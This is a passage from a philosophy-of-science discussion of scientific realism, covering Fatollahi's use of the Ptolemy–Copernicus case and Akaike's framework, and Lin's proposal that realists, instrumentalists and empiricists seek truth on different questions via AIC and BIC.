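The realist doesn't have a complete explanation either. If our theories succeed because their basic ideas are nearly true, we can ask how scientists came to have them. The only answer Fatollahi can think of is one like Descartes's, that a benevolent God gave us the right concepts. He thinks even Descartes would not have wanted to defend that answer by pointing to the success of science.

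### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Fatollahi's main historical example is the choice between Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems of astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the sun and planets go round the Earth, and each planet moves on small circles, called *epicycles*, that are carried round on larger ones. In Copernicus's system, the Earth and the other planets go round the sun. The Earth's yearly motion alone accounts for effects that Ptolemy had to reproduce with separate circles for each planet.

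According to Fatollahi, seventeenth-century astronomers had a great many observations, and the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems fitted them about equally well. Simplicity could therefore decide in favour of Copernicus, as Fatollahi's account of scientific method predicts. He adds that a Ptolemaic system with enough epicycles could fit any past observations but would predict new ones much worse, because it had far more adjustable parameters.

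The two parts of this account don't fit together well. In Akaike's framework, each unneeded parameter in a model fitted to n observations adds 1/n of the noise variance to the average squared error. If Ptolemy's system had 20 extra parameters and astronomers had fitted it to 10,000 observations, its squared error would rise by only 0.2%, so the two systems would predict almost equally well. Ptolemy's system would predict much worse only if it were fitted to few observations or were wrong in some way that new observations exposed.

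AIC may also not apply at all. Forster and Sober explained the choice in a similar way in 1994, but Larski rejects their explanation for two reasons taken from Kieseppä. First, nobody has proved that the framework works for periodic functions, which describe circular motion, and it fails in some known cases. Second, neither system was a statistical hypothesis, because neither gave probabilities for the observations. The first problem is serious because counting parameters can greatly understate how flexible a periodic function is, as in the earlier example of rules based on sin(ax).

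Even if the explanation works, the case illustrates how little Fatollahi's version of realism supports. If both systems fitted a large body of observations, both were close to the truth in KL divergence over that range. Yet they disagree about whether the Earth moves, so an astronomer who relied only on predictive success would have had no strong reason to believe either system on that point. Fatollahi accepts that realists need another argument for beliefs of this kind. Newton later supplied a plausible one, because the Earth's orbit gives nearly the same value for the sun's pull as the orbits of the other five planets.

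### Lin's common ground

Lin leaves the dispute over aims open and proposes that each side is looking for a true answer, but to a different question. Realists ask which model is true. Instrumentalists ask which model predicts best, and they should want the true answer to that. Constructive empiricists ask whether all of a theory's consequences for observation are true. For each question, we can look for the method that converges on the right answer in the strongest sense that any method can achieve.

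The choice between AIC and BIC shows how this works. Section 1.2 of Lin's paper reverses their penalties, with AIC giving more priority to simplicity and BIC to fit, but Section 1.3 correctly describes AIC as the blunter version of Ockham's razor and BIC as the sharper one. The results Lin cites lead to these recommendations.

| Question | Assumption about the candidates | Recommended rule |
|---|---|---|
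| Which model is true? | One of them is true | BIC |
| Which model predicts best? | One of them is true | BIC |
| Which model predicts best? | None of them is true | AIC |
| Which model predicts best? | None | A rule between AIC and BIC |

An instrumentalist doesn't have to use AIC, and can use the same rule as a realist if both think that one of the candidate models is true. These recommendations concern long-run performance for each possible truth, so they don't protect against BIC's poor predictions when an effect is close to BIC's detection threshold.

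Lin thinks one disagreement remains, and that it is more about evidence than aims. He returns to Perrin's two estimates of the number of molecules, which would look the same in a world with atoms as in one where they agreed only by coincidence, so no method can find the truth in both worlds.

Anti-realists withhold judgement as long as the estimates agree. They are never wrong, but they never reach the truth in any world that contains atoms. Realists accept atoms and are wrong only in the worlds where the agreement is a coincidence, so Lin says that their method finds the truth *almost everywhere*. He proves that only methods like the realist's meet the highest standard achievable in this problem.

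Anti-realists can accept the proof but reject its standard of success. In their view, a method for answering a question has to find the truth in every possible world that the inquiry allows, and if no method can, we should not expect an answer. Realists accept a method that finds the truth in almost every world. Lin suspects that the debate can't be resolved unless someone finds a good argument for a particular standard.

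He also thinks that this disagreement underlies the one about aims. He argues that it makes sense to look for a theory with some property only if evidence could justify believing that a theory has that property. Someone who thinks that no evidence could justify belief in atoms therefore has a reason not to make the truth about atoms an aim of science. Rescher would disagree, since his realism of intent allows us to aim at a truth that we could never be justified in claiming to have reached.
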